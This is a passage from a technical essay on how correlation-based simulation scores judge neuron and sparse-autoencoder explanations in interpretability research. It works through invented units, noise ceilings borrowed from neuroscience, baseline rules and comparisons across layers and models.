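It's hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from the feedback. The comparison method uses one explanation per concept, the most typical of its group, while the full method can choose from 40 new candidates. Sampling 40 explanations without feedback and keeping the best might achieve a good part of the gain. Liu and colleagues also define the score on a validation set, the same kind of text the method uses to select explanations. If the reported averages come from the same excerpts used for selection, they partly reflect luck.

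Some of the revisions mainly add emphasis. One changed "activates when encountering the plus symbol" to "achieves its highest activation when detecting the plus symbol" and added a detail about lines of code that a programmer has just inserted. That detail could help a simulator predict activations on the right tokens, but the claim about "highest activation" can't raise the score if it only scales up all the predictions.

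### Changing the unit to suit the explanation

If no explanation of a neuron scores well, a researcher can look for something else to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for directions, or weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, that were easy to explain. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure:

1. Start with a random direction and write an explanation of it in the usual way.
2. Simulate the direction's activations from the explanation.
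3. Hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction to increase its correlation with them.
4. Write an explanation of the new direction and repeat.

In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of neurons.

The mathematics of the third step helps in interpreting this result. Let $x$ be the vector of neuron activations on a token and $w$ the direction, so that the direction's activation is $w^\top x$. Let $c$ contain each neuron's covariance with the simulated activations, and let $\Sigma$ contain the neurons' variances and their covariances with one another. Then

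$$r(w) = \frac{w^\top c}{\sigma_s\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}},$$

which is highest when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$. Those are the weights that linear regression would give for predicting the simulator's output from the layer's neurons. Following the correlation upward therefore turns the direction into a detector for whatever the explanation describes.

So a high score shows that the layer contains enough information to detect, say, legal text, but not that the model treats "legal text" as a unit or uses that direction. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they learn their directions without using explanations. The search also needs fresh text for its final scores, because a direction with 6,400 adjustable weights could match almost any simulated activations perfectly on the 640 tokens used to fit it.

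Bills and colleagues also raised scores by training models with different activation functions, including a sparse one mentioned in their list of contributions. A sparse activation function might make neurons easier to understand, but it could also raise the score just by removing background activity that no short explanation would predict.

### A unit with two roles

A hypothetical unit fires at strength 10 on legal terms, which make up 1% of tokens, and at strength 2 on cooking terms, which make up another 4%. It outputs 0 everywhere else. Cooking terms account for four-fifths of its firings.

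The unit's average activation is $0.01 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 2 = 0.18$, and its variance is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.04 \times 4 - 0.18^2 = 1.1276$. If the explanation mentions only legal terms and the simulator predicts 1 on them and 0 elsewhere, the covariance is $0.1 - 0.01 \times 0.18 = 0.0982$ and the variance of the predictions is 0.0099. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{0.0982}{\sqrt{1.1276 \times 0.0099}} \approx 0.93.$$

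The table gives the scores for other explanations, assuming that the simulator recognises every term correctly.

| Explanation | Prediction on legal terms | Prediction on cooking terms | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 10 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Legal and cooking terms | 10 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Cooking terms | 0 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Strongly on cooking, weakly on legal terms | 2 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Strongly on legal, moderately on cooking terms | 10 | 5 | 0.92 |
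| Strongly on legal, weakly on cooking terms | 10 | 2 | 1.00 |

"Legal and cooking terms" identifies every firing with no false positives, but it scores much lower than an explanation that misses 80% of the firings, because correlation depends on squared errors. After calibration, ignoring the cooking terms leaves a total squared error of about 15 per 100 tokens. Predicting the same value for both kinds of term leaves about 51, because the best common value is 3.6, which is far too low for the legal terms. Always predicting the average would leave 113.

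A simple rule gives the point at which it pays to mention a weaker role without stating its strength. Let $k$ be how many times as common the weaker role is, and $u$ its strength as a fraction of the stronger role's. For a unit that rarely fires, adding the weaker role to an on-or-off prediction raises the correlation only if

$$u > \frac{\sqrt{1+k}-1}{k}.$$

When the weaker role is four times as common as the stronger one, as it is here, it must be at least 31% as strong. The threshold is 41% when the two roles are equally common, and it approaches 50% as the weaker role becomes very rare. The cooking terms are 20% as strong, well below the 31% they would need.

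Stating the relative strength solves the problem, even if the simulator applies it only roughly. With legal terms at 10, mentioning cooking raises the score as long as the simulator predicts less than about 4.7 for it. But the explainer needs information about the strengths to state them. Choi and colleagues' prompt marks the strongly activating tokens and leaves out the numbers, which raised scores compared with the original format, where every token had a number beside it. Their prompt gives the explainer little information about whether one highlighted word activated the neuron five times as much as another.

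Depending on the test text, leaving out the cooking role can lower the score even less. Suppose there are 20 top excerpts of 65 tokens, each containing five legal terms and no cooking terms, and five random excerpts of the same length containing both at their normal rates. The explanation "legal terms" then scores about 0.997. Adding a perfect description of the cooking role could raise the score by only 0.003, far too little to influence a choice between candidates.

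Liu and colleagues' method of scoring each concept separately would help here. The cooking explanation would score 1 instead of 0.35 if its test left out legal text. However, their method finds a neuron's concepts by examining its strongest excerpts. These would probably all be about law, in which case the explainer would see no cooking text and couldn't identify cooking as a concept.

A ranking test would score the incomplete explanations differently than correlation does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes showing a language model three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a feature's activation range, and asking it to rank them using the explanation. Suppose the strongest passage is about law, the middle one about cooking and the weakest about the weather. "Legal terms" identifies only the strongest passage, and "legal and cooking terms" identifies only the weakest.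 In either case the model would have to guess the order of the other two and would be right half the time, so neither explanation would have an advantage.

The same paper checked whether different tests detect when an explanation swaps high and middle activation strengths. On 80 synthetic features, the ranking test always scored the correct explanation higher. Predicting activations in fixed intervals, as the original simulation method does, scored it higher for 67. Tests that measure only whether a feature fires did so for at most 22. A scale from 0 to 10 therefore lets a researcher detect many errors of strength, if the explanation makes a claim about strength.

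Other rewards focus even more on the strongest firings. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer with a reward that doesn't use correlation. A language model writes several texts to fit each candidate explanation, and the reward is the highest activation that any of them produces. This favours explanations that name a specific trigger. For one feature, an explanation about the programming language Dart led to a text with an activation of 135.5, while a vaguer one about web development and programming led to an activation of 0. But for the two-role unit, "legal terms" would get a reward of 10, and adding cooking to the explanation couldn't increase it. "Legal and cooking terms" would also get 10 if at least one of the texts was about law.

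One can check whether an explanation misses a role by removing the strongest firings from the test and recomputing the correlation. This takes little compute because it reuses the same simulated activations. In the example, removing all tokens with activations above 5 leaves "legal terms" with a constant prediction of 0, so its score is undefined, while "legal and cooking terms" scores 1. The check works only if the test contains some weaker firings.

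### Explanations with weights

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng identify a ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. They show that earlier methods describe only its response to snow. Their own explanations, which are weighted sums of concepts, cover both responses and give the strength of each.

The weights come from a regression that uses either human labels or SigLIP's estimates to predict the neuron's activation across all the training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then builds a short explanation from the concepts with the largest weights. It adds a concept only if this raises the correlation on a validation set by more than 0.02, and stops at ten concepts.

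Adding cooking terms with a suitable weight would raise the correlation for the invented unit from 0.93 to 1, which easily passes this test. But if the unit responded to cooking terms at strength 1 instead of 2, legal terms alone would score 0.981 and the search would stop, still omitting four-fifths of the firings from the explanation. Weights therefore make weak roles easier to include but don't remove the preference for strong ones.

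Scores rose substantially in all five image classifiers that Oikarinen and Weng tested. The table compares average correlations on held-out images for their method and CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method, which assigns each neuron a single concept.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted, human labels | Weighted, SigLIP estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
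| VGG-16 | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

Weights are only one possible reason for the improvement. The new explanations for ResNet-50 contain between four and five concepts on average, and the method fits the whole activation range, not just the top. In the later crowd-sourced study, the method still ranked first when limited to one concept per neuron, which suggests that fitting the whole range matters by itself. The SigLIP version also benefited from a simulator in the same model family. When Oikarinen and Weng switched to a CLIP simulator, the SigLIP version's score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.187 to 0.173.

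The weights are also not always easy to interpret as strengths. For one neuron, the weight for "lemur" is 2.12 with human labels and 3.20 with SigLIP's estimates. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such gaps to differences between the two sets of concept values. Within one explanation, a weight of 4 should still mean roughly twice the response of a weight of 2, if the concept estimates are equally well calibrated. Readers also have to make sense of combinations such as 2.45 times "decapod crustacean" plus 1.30 times "wind instrument".

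### Whether strong activations deserve more weight

The preference for strong firings may be justified. An activation of 10 sends the next layer a signal five times as large as an activation of 2, so if the explanation is meant to account for the neuron's influence on the model, it makes sense for a mistake about a strong firing to count more. But with squared errors, missing an activation of 10 counts about 25 times as much as missing an activation of 2. Weighted this way, legal terms account for about 86% of the two-role unit's activity, compared with 56% if each firing counts in proportion to its strength.

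Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then calculated what share of the total absolute change came from those highly activating images.

The table shows their results beside an illustrative calculation for a neuron whose activations follow an exponential distribution. This distribution reasonably approximates the upper range of at least one neuron in their paper, because that neuron's cut-offs for the top 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of images are almost evenly spaced, at 6.4, 4.6, 2.9 and 1.1. The last two columns give the shares of the neuron's total activation and of its variance, which correlation depends on.

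| Images | Measured influence, all layers | Measured influence, layer 4 | Share of activation (calculated) | Share of variance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 33% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 33% | 63% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% | 85% | 74% |

The defence is partly right, since the top 0.2% of images have over seven times the influence of an average image. But the measured influence of the strongest images is much closer to their share of activation than to their share of variance. If real neurons resemble those assumed in the calculation, correlation gives the top 10% of images about twice as much weight as their influence justifies. This comparison is rough because the measurements average over many neurons with different distributions.

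The answer also depends on how one measures influence. Oikarinen and Weng's measure depends partly on absolute changes in loss, which are roughly proportional to small changes in activation. The divergence in Bills and colleagues' ablation score grows with the square of those changes in activation, so it would give strong activations more weight. Squared errors are easier to justify for a researcher who cares most about occasional large disruptions than for one who wants to account for all of a neuron's effects.

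There is less evidence for language models. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on neurons activating below their top range, on text that the neurons' descriptions might not fit. They also report "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. A neuron's role at these lower activations may be what matters to someone investigating a particular output, even if it contributes little to the correlation.

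## Why equal correlations can hide unequal explanations

In the examples so far, several different faults have each lowered a score to about 0.71. A score of 0.71 leaves half of the variance unexplained, but it doesn't show what that half consists of. Two explanations that are about equally good can also get very different scores, because some units' activity is much harder to predict from a short description.

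### Four units with the same explanation

Take four invented units that all have the explanation "legal terms". The test contains 100,000 tokens, including 1,000 legal terms. The simulator predicts 1 on every legal term and 0 on everything else, so its predictions are identical for all four units. Only the true activations differ:

- The graded unit fires on every legal term and nothing else, with strength 3 on 200 of them and 0.5 on the other 800.
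- The criminal-law unit fires with strength 1 on the 500 legal terms that concern criminal law.
- The law-and-medicine unit fires with strength 1 on every legal term and also on 1,000 medical terms.
- The fluctuating unit fires with strength 1 on every legal term. Elsewhere its activation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

In the table, a unit counts as firing when its activation is above 0.4. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the firing strengths divided by their average.

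| Unit | $r$ | Precision | Recall | Spread | $r$ with activations below 0.4 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Criminal-law | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Law-and-medicine | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fluctuating | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A reader can correctly conclude that the graded unit fires on legal terms and only on legal terms. The explanation omits whatever separates the 200 strong terms from the rest. The large spread reveals this omission, which is serious because the strong terms supply 90% of the unit's total squared activation.

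The criminal-law unit fires only on legal terms, and it fires on just half of them. The explanation therefore has low precision and needs a condition that narrows it. The law-and-medicine unit fires on every legal term, but it also fires often on other text, so the explanation has low recall and is missing something. The unit might have two unrelated roles, or it might respond to something broader, such as professional jargon.

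The explanation of the fluctuating unit correctly predicts every firing and its strength. Setting small activations to 0 raises the correlation to 1, so the whole shortfall comes from background activity. That activity may be more than noise. Each deviation is small, but the absolute values of all 99,000 add up to almost eight times the total for the firings.

These statistics depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 excludes the graded unit's weak firings, which lowers its precision to 0.2 and makes "legal terms" look far too broad. A plot of true against predicted activations needs no threshold. Where the predicted activation is 1, the graded unit has true activations of 0.5 and 3, while the criminal-law unit has 0 and 1. Where the predicted activation is 0, the law-and-medicine unit has 1,000 points at full strength, while the fluctuating unit has a spread of low activations.

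Real units probably have some of each fault. For a rarely firing unit and a yes-or-no prediction, the earlier formulas combine into

$$r^2 \approx \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{1 + \kappa^2 + \eta^2/p},$$

where $\kappa$ is the spread, $\eta$ the relative size of the background and $p$ the firing rate, as before. This assumes that the missed firings are about as strong as the predicted ones. A precision and recall of 0.85, a spread of 0.4 and a background of 5% at a firing rate of 1% together give 0.72. None of those faults looks serious by itself, and fixing any one of them would raise the score only modestly.

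### Interpretable features with unequal scores

Bricken and colleagues provide a real example of the opposite problem. They chose four features from their one-layer model that they judged to have clear meanings, and wrote a small program, or proxy, to detect the kind of text each one responds to. The proxy estimates

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive when a string $s$ is more likely in the hypothesised context than in the dataset as a whole. For DNA, the context is random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. For base64, a way of writing binary data as text, it is random strings of letters, digits, "+" and "/". For Arabic and Hebrew, the proxy uses the ranges of character codes assigned to each script.

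A proxy serves as both explanation and simulator, so no language model can misread it. The researchers correlated each proxy with its feature, using 40 million tokens in the Arabic case. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and searched it for the feature whose activations best matched those of the original feature.

| Feature | $r$ with proxy | $r$ with matching feature in second model | Reasons Bricken and colleagues give for the proxy's shortfall |
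|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Proxy too strict: it misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover the prefix "al-" and the first parts of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature may cover the token that begins most Hebrew characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Proxy too broad: it also responds to hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

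The base64 proxy explains only 14% of its feature's variance, while the DNA proxy explains 64%. But "base64 text" doesn't seem four or five times worse than "DNA sequences" as an explanation. Someone who knows what base64 is might well exclude a hexadecimal string, which uses only digits and the letters A to F, but the proxy can't. In that respect, the low score reflects the proxy's limits more than the explanation's. The explanation is also incomplete, though, because separate features respond to some base64 text, including single digits.

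The DNA proxy errs in the other direction. In the examples Bricken and colleagues show, the feature was nearly always right when the two disagreed. For instance, the feature fires on "TGG AGT", but the proxy misses it because of the space.

For Arabic, much of the shortfall in correlation comes from how the model's features divide up the text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of the tokens on which its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues call this specificity. They care about it more than whether the feature fires on every Arabic token, because they mainly want to rule out a feature with several unrelated meanings. Correlation penalises a feature both for firing on other text and for missing Arabic tokens. A feature can therefore respond almost exclusively to Arabic at high activations and still score lower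 because other features cover the rest of the Arabic text.

The matching features show that the proxies' shortfalls aren't due to randomness. A feature in a separately trained model correlates with the base64 feature at 0.85, so most of the base64 feature's activity must follow some regular pattern that the proxy doesn't capture. The correlation doesn't show that a short English sentence could capture that pattern. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these four features because they were easy to analyse, so ordinary features may have larger and less tidy gaps.

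The base64 proxy is too broad, but an explanation that is too narrow received the same score. In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the explanation "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data" scored 0.38, even though in one excerpt the feature had an activation of 5.5 on "£" and 3.7 on "€", as well as 4.9 on "$".

### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

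Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a model with recordings from a living neuron. If an animal hears the same sound ten times, the neuron responds a little differently each time. Even a perfect model of how the neuron responds to sound can't predict those differences. A correlation of 0.5 might therefore come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a poor model of one that responds consistently, as Schoppe, Harper and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (2016).

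Their solution is to divide the correlation by the highest value that any model could reach. Suppose an experimenter presents a series of sounds $N$ times and averages the responses. The variance of a single presentation's response has two parts: the signal power $SP$, which recurs each time, and the noise power $NP$, which doesn't. Averaging leaves the signal unchanged but reduces the noise to $NP/N$, so the ceiling is

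$$r_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{SP}{SP + NP/N}}, \qquad r_{norm} = \frac{r}{r_{max}}.$$

The square of the normalised correlation, $r^2/r_{max}^2$, is the share of the explainable variance that the model explains. If the noise power is ten times the signal power and the experimenter averages ten presentations, a perfect model of the neuron would have a raw correlation of $r_{max} = 0.71$. A model with a raw correlation of 0.5 would then have a normalised correlation of 0.71. It would explain a quarter of the total variance, which is half of the explainable variance.

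To find the signal power, let $V$ be the variance of the averaged response and $TP$ the average variance of the individual responses. Since $V = SP + NP/N$ and $TP = SP + NP$,

$$SP = \frac{N V - TP}{N-1}.$$

An older method split the presentations into two halves, correlated the averages of the halves and extrapolated from the result. Since 20 presentations can be split in half in 92,378 ways, Schoppe and colleagues recommend the direct formula.

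Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, subtract the expected effect of noise from the numerator and denominator of $r^2$ instead. Let $\nu_i$ be the model's prediction for stimulus $i$ and $Y_i$ the neuron's average response over $n$ repeats, with $m$ stimuli in all. Write $S_{\nu Y}$ for the sum of the products of their deviations from their averages, $S_\nu$ and $S_Y$ for the sums of squared deviations, and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the estimated variance between repeats. The corrected value is

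$$\hat r^2_{ER} = \frac{S_{\nu Y}^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}S_\nu}{S_\nu S_Y - (m-1)\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}S_\nu}.$$

In a simulation with 362 stimuli, four repeats and a moderately noisy neuron, a perfect model had an average $r^2$ of 0.67 before correction and 1.00 after.

The correction is only as accurate as the noise estimate. Pospisil and Bair compared their method with earlier ones and found that Schoppe and colleagues' version performed about as well as theirs. But one published method gave an average of 1.04 when the true value was 0.5, which would make a mediocre model look perfect. Some real recordings were so noisy that the confidence interval for the corrected value ran from 0 to 1.

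### Why a network has no noise ceiling

A language model's unit gives the same activation every time it processes the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the noise power is zero and the ceiling is 1. All the variance is explainable in the sense that the network itself is a perfect model of it. Dividing a score by the neuroscientists' ceiling would therefore not change it.

Exact repetition requires exactly the same input. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recomputed activations for stored snippets but left out the marker that normally opens a text. The median correlation across features between the recomputed and stored activations was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 once it was restored. When the marker was missing, the first real word took its place and received most of the features' total activation. Anyone who made this mistake would be scoring explanations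 against numbers nearly unrelated to the stored activations. The fix is to restore the marker, since normalising the score would only conceal the bug.

The correlation in a simulation test may be limited because the simulator does not recognise what the explanation describes, because the predictions have too few possible values to match graded activations, or because the unit does more than a sentence can describe. These limits depend on the researcher's choices, and a better simulator or a longer explanation can raise them. By contrast, no change to a model of a living neuron can make the neuron's responses more repeatable.

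A simulator's consistent errors are harder to measure than its random ones. Repeating the simulation reveals random variation, and Jev, the simulator in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gave almost the same predictions on each run. But a simulator that misinterprets an explanation will probably do so in the same way each time, so repeating the simulation is unlikely to reveal the error.

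### Ceilings that a researcher could estimate

The ceiling on yes-or-no predictions is the easiest to calculate, because it needs only the true activations. For a fixed number of predicted firings, the correlation is highest when they fall on the tokens with the highest activations. A researcher can sort the tokens by activation, compute the correlation for predicting the top one, the top two and so on, and take the maximum. For the four invented units, this gives:

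| Unit | Score of "legal terms" | Best yes-or-no prediction | Score divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Criminal-law | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Law-and-medicine | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Fluctuating | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The normalised score correctly identifies the fluctuating unit as the one that a yes-or-no explanation can't describe any better. But it barely helps with the graded unit, where the best prediction marks only the 200 strong terms and leaves out the other 800. An explanation that covers every firing therefore falls well short of the ceiling set by that prediction. Normalising by this ceiling still gives more weight to strong firings, as correlation does.

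One could estimate the simulator's limit by testing it on artificial units with known descriptions. For example, a text search could produce a series that is 1 on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and 0 everywhere else. If the simulator is given exactly that description and scores 0.9, the missing 0.1 is due to the simulator rather than the description. But a program can only produce such series for simple patterns, and a simulator's score on those is weak evidence of how well it handles a more complex pattern such as sarcasm.

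Comparing simulators gives a rough idea of how much the simulator limits the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gave the same explanations of 49 features, and the same natural text, to Jev and to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jev's scores averaged 0.331 and Llama's 0.194. Both simulators scored close to zero with shuffled explanations, so both were using the explanations, but Llama's predictions captured much less of what they conveyed. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Llama again scored lower, averaging 0.125 against Jev's 0.197. Researchers who used only Llama could easily attribute low scores to the explanations when the simulator was the cause.

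The limit set by an explanation's length is the hardest to estimate. A researcher could allow 10 words, then 50, then 200, and see where the score levels off. Bricken and colleagues found matching features in a second model, and such matches show how well something other than the unit itself can predict its activity. But a feature isn't a written explanation, so the correlation of 0.85 for the base64 feature may be higher than any explanation people would want to read could achieve.

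The results for simulators and explanation length are only the best scores so far, so unlike the noise ceiling, they don't rule out higher ones. Dividing by them will usually make an explanation look closer to the limit than it is, and the normalised score will fall whenever someone builds a better simulator. Reporting the raw correlation beside each estimated limit would be clearer than combining them into one number.

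### Ranking units

Pospisil and Bair warn that if noise varies from neuron to neuron, uncorrected scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model. Background activity and unequal firing strengths have the same effect on scores for units in a network. Ranking units by correlation therefore partly ranks them by how neatly they switch on and off. The top-ranked units may have the best explanations or just the activations that are easiest to describe.

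Comparing two explanations of the same unit on the same text avoids most of this problem, because the background and the firing strengths are the same for both. The comparison still needs enough text to distinguish the explanations, and it still favours the one that best covers the strong firings.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports a comparison in which features' rankings carried over between two sets of text better than their scores did. Jev scored the explanations of 49 features on natural text and on snippets from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes sparse autoencoder features with their explanations. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, which is reasonably high but below what the reliability of the scores would have allowed. The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on natural text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on natural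 text. The two sets also differed in the length of the excerpts and the share of inactive ones, so the drop can't be attributed to any one difference.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking a ranking's stability before relying on it. The check repeats the evaluation with one choice changed, usually the draw. The result passes if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They describe passing as a minimum condition for a reliable comparison, not proof that the scores measure the right thing. A ranking that mostly reflected background activity could easily pass.

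### What a cut-off of 0.8 requires

Bills and colleagues singled out neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. A fixed cut-off allows much more of some faults than of others. The next table uses the formula for combined faults to show what an explanation needs to reach 0.8 on ordinary text if it predicts only yes or no and has a single fault.

| Only fault | Requirement for $r \geq 0.8$ |
|---|---|
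| False alarms | Precision of at least 0.64 |
| Missed firings | Recall of at least 0.64 |
| Unequal firing strengths | Spread of at most 0.75 |
| Background activity, firing rate 1% | Background at most 7.5% of firing strength |
| Background activity, firing rate 0.1% | Background at most 2.4% of firing strength |

An explanation can pass even when more than a third of the firings it predicts are wrong. One that predicts every firing correctly can still fail if the unit fires on only one token in a thousand and its background is 3% of its firing strength. Only one of the four proxies that Bricken and colleagues wrote, the one for DNA, would pass.

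On some tests, a high score doesn't require an explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined Neuronpedia's stored examples for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. These examples are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the feature's strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that predicts 1 on the middle token and 0 everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.732, higher than the score of any of the four invented units. On new excerpts built with the strongest activation at a random position, the same rule scored 0.003.

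The paper recommends reporting each score beside the best score that a rule ignoring the explanation gets on the same test items. This seems more useful than any fixed cut-off, because a correlation of 0.5 is good evidence for an explanation if such rules score close to zero, but very little evidence if they score 0.73.

A recent dispute shows how much the share of neurons counted as "understood" depends on the criterion. In 2023, a third of one percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons reached a simulation score of 0.8. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project, had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons by his own count. In October 2026, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

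Better tools probably explain part of the increase, but "one main meaning" is also a much easier standard to meet than a correlation of 0.8. The graded, criminal-law and fluctuating units would all meet it, though none scores above 0.71. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata's best-known figure, about 90%, comes from a much newer model, Qwen3-32B, and from treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

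### Comparing layers and models

Bills and colleagues found that their method worked poorly on larger models and suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. That may be right, but lower average scores can't establish it. Background activity lowers scores more for units that rarely fire, so a layer with more of these units can have a lower average even if every explanation predicts every firing correctly. A fair comparison would at least include each layer's firing rates and background activity, or use units matched on both.

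High average scores can also mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares explanation scores for sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with randomized weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models, even though a random network has learned nothing about language. In a control that gave the trained model random input for every token, the scores fell close to chance.

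Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing, the marked-token test, because simulation required too much compute. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about simulation scores, although earlier research found that the two kinds of score correlate. The result is also plausible for simulation, because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, and a feature that fires on a single word is very easy to explain and simulate.

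The explanations of the random networks' features may be perfectly accurate. What differs is the kind of thing they describe. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $q_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ of the vocabulary, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v.$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature fires on only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract patterns. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, since a feature that fired on arbitrary words would also have high entropy. But reported alongside a correlation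 of 0.8, it would help distinguish a feature for the word "span" from one for a legal argument.

### Comparing neurons with features

Comparisons between kinds of sparse autoencoder have some of the same problems. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two designs, Matryoshka and Standard, on Pythia-160M. The designs' average simulation scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. On fuzzing, the difference was 0.01. It is hard to tell from these results whether one design produces more interpretable features or merely features that suit the simulation test.

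The choice of features to score can also affect the comparison. On Pythia-160M, 258 of the sampled features had at least one activating example in the Pile, but only 215 did in Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten activating examples removed 51% of the features for Apertus-8B. If one design has more rare features than another, a rule like this will remove more of its features, and the two averages will cover different parts of each autoencoder.

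Background activity also lowers the scores of neurons relative to features, most of which don't have it. After removing this activity with a threshold, as suggested earlier, a researcher could use precision and recall to see whether the remaining gap comes from explanations that are too broad or from neurons with several roles. In the second case, the higher scores for features would be a real finding.

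Even then, the finding would be about how easy the units are to describe, and features could be easier to describe without being better units for tracing how a model produces its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and uses neurons to trace circuits, the sets of connected units behind a particular behaviour. A researcher who needs a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour might therefore do just as well with neurons, even if each neuron's explanation has a lower correlation.
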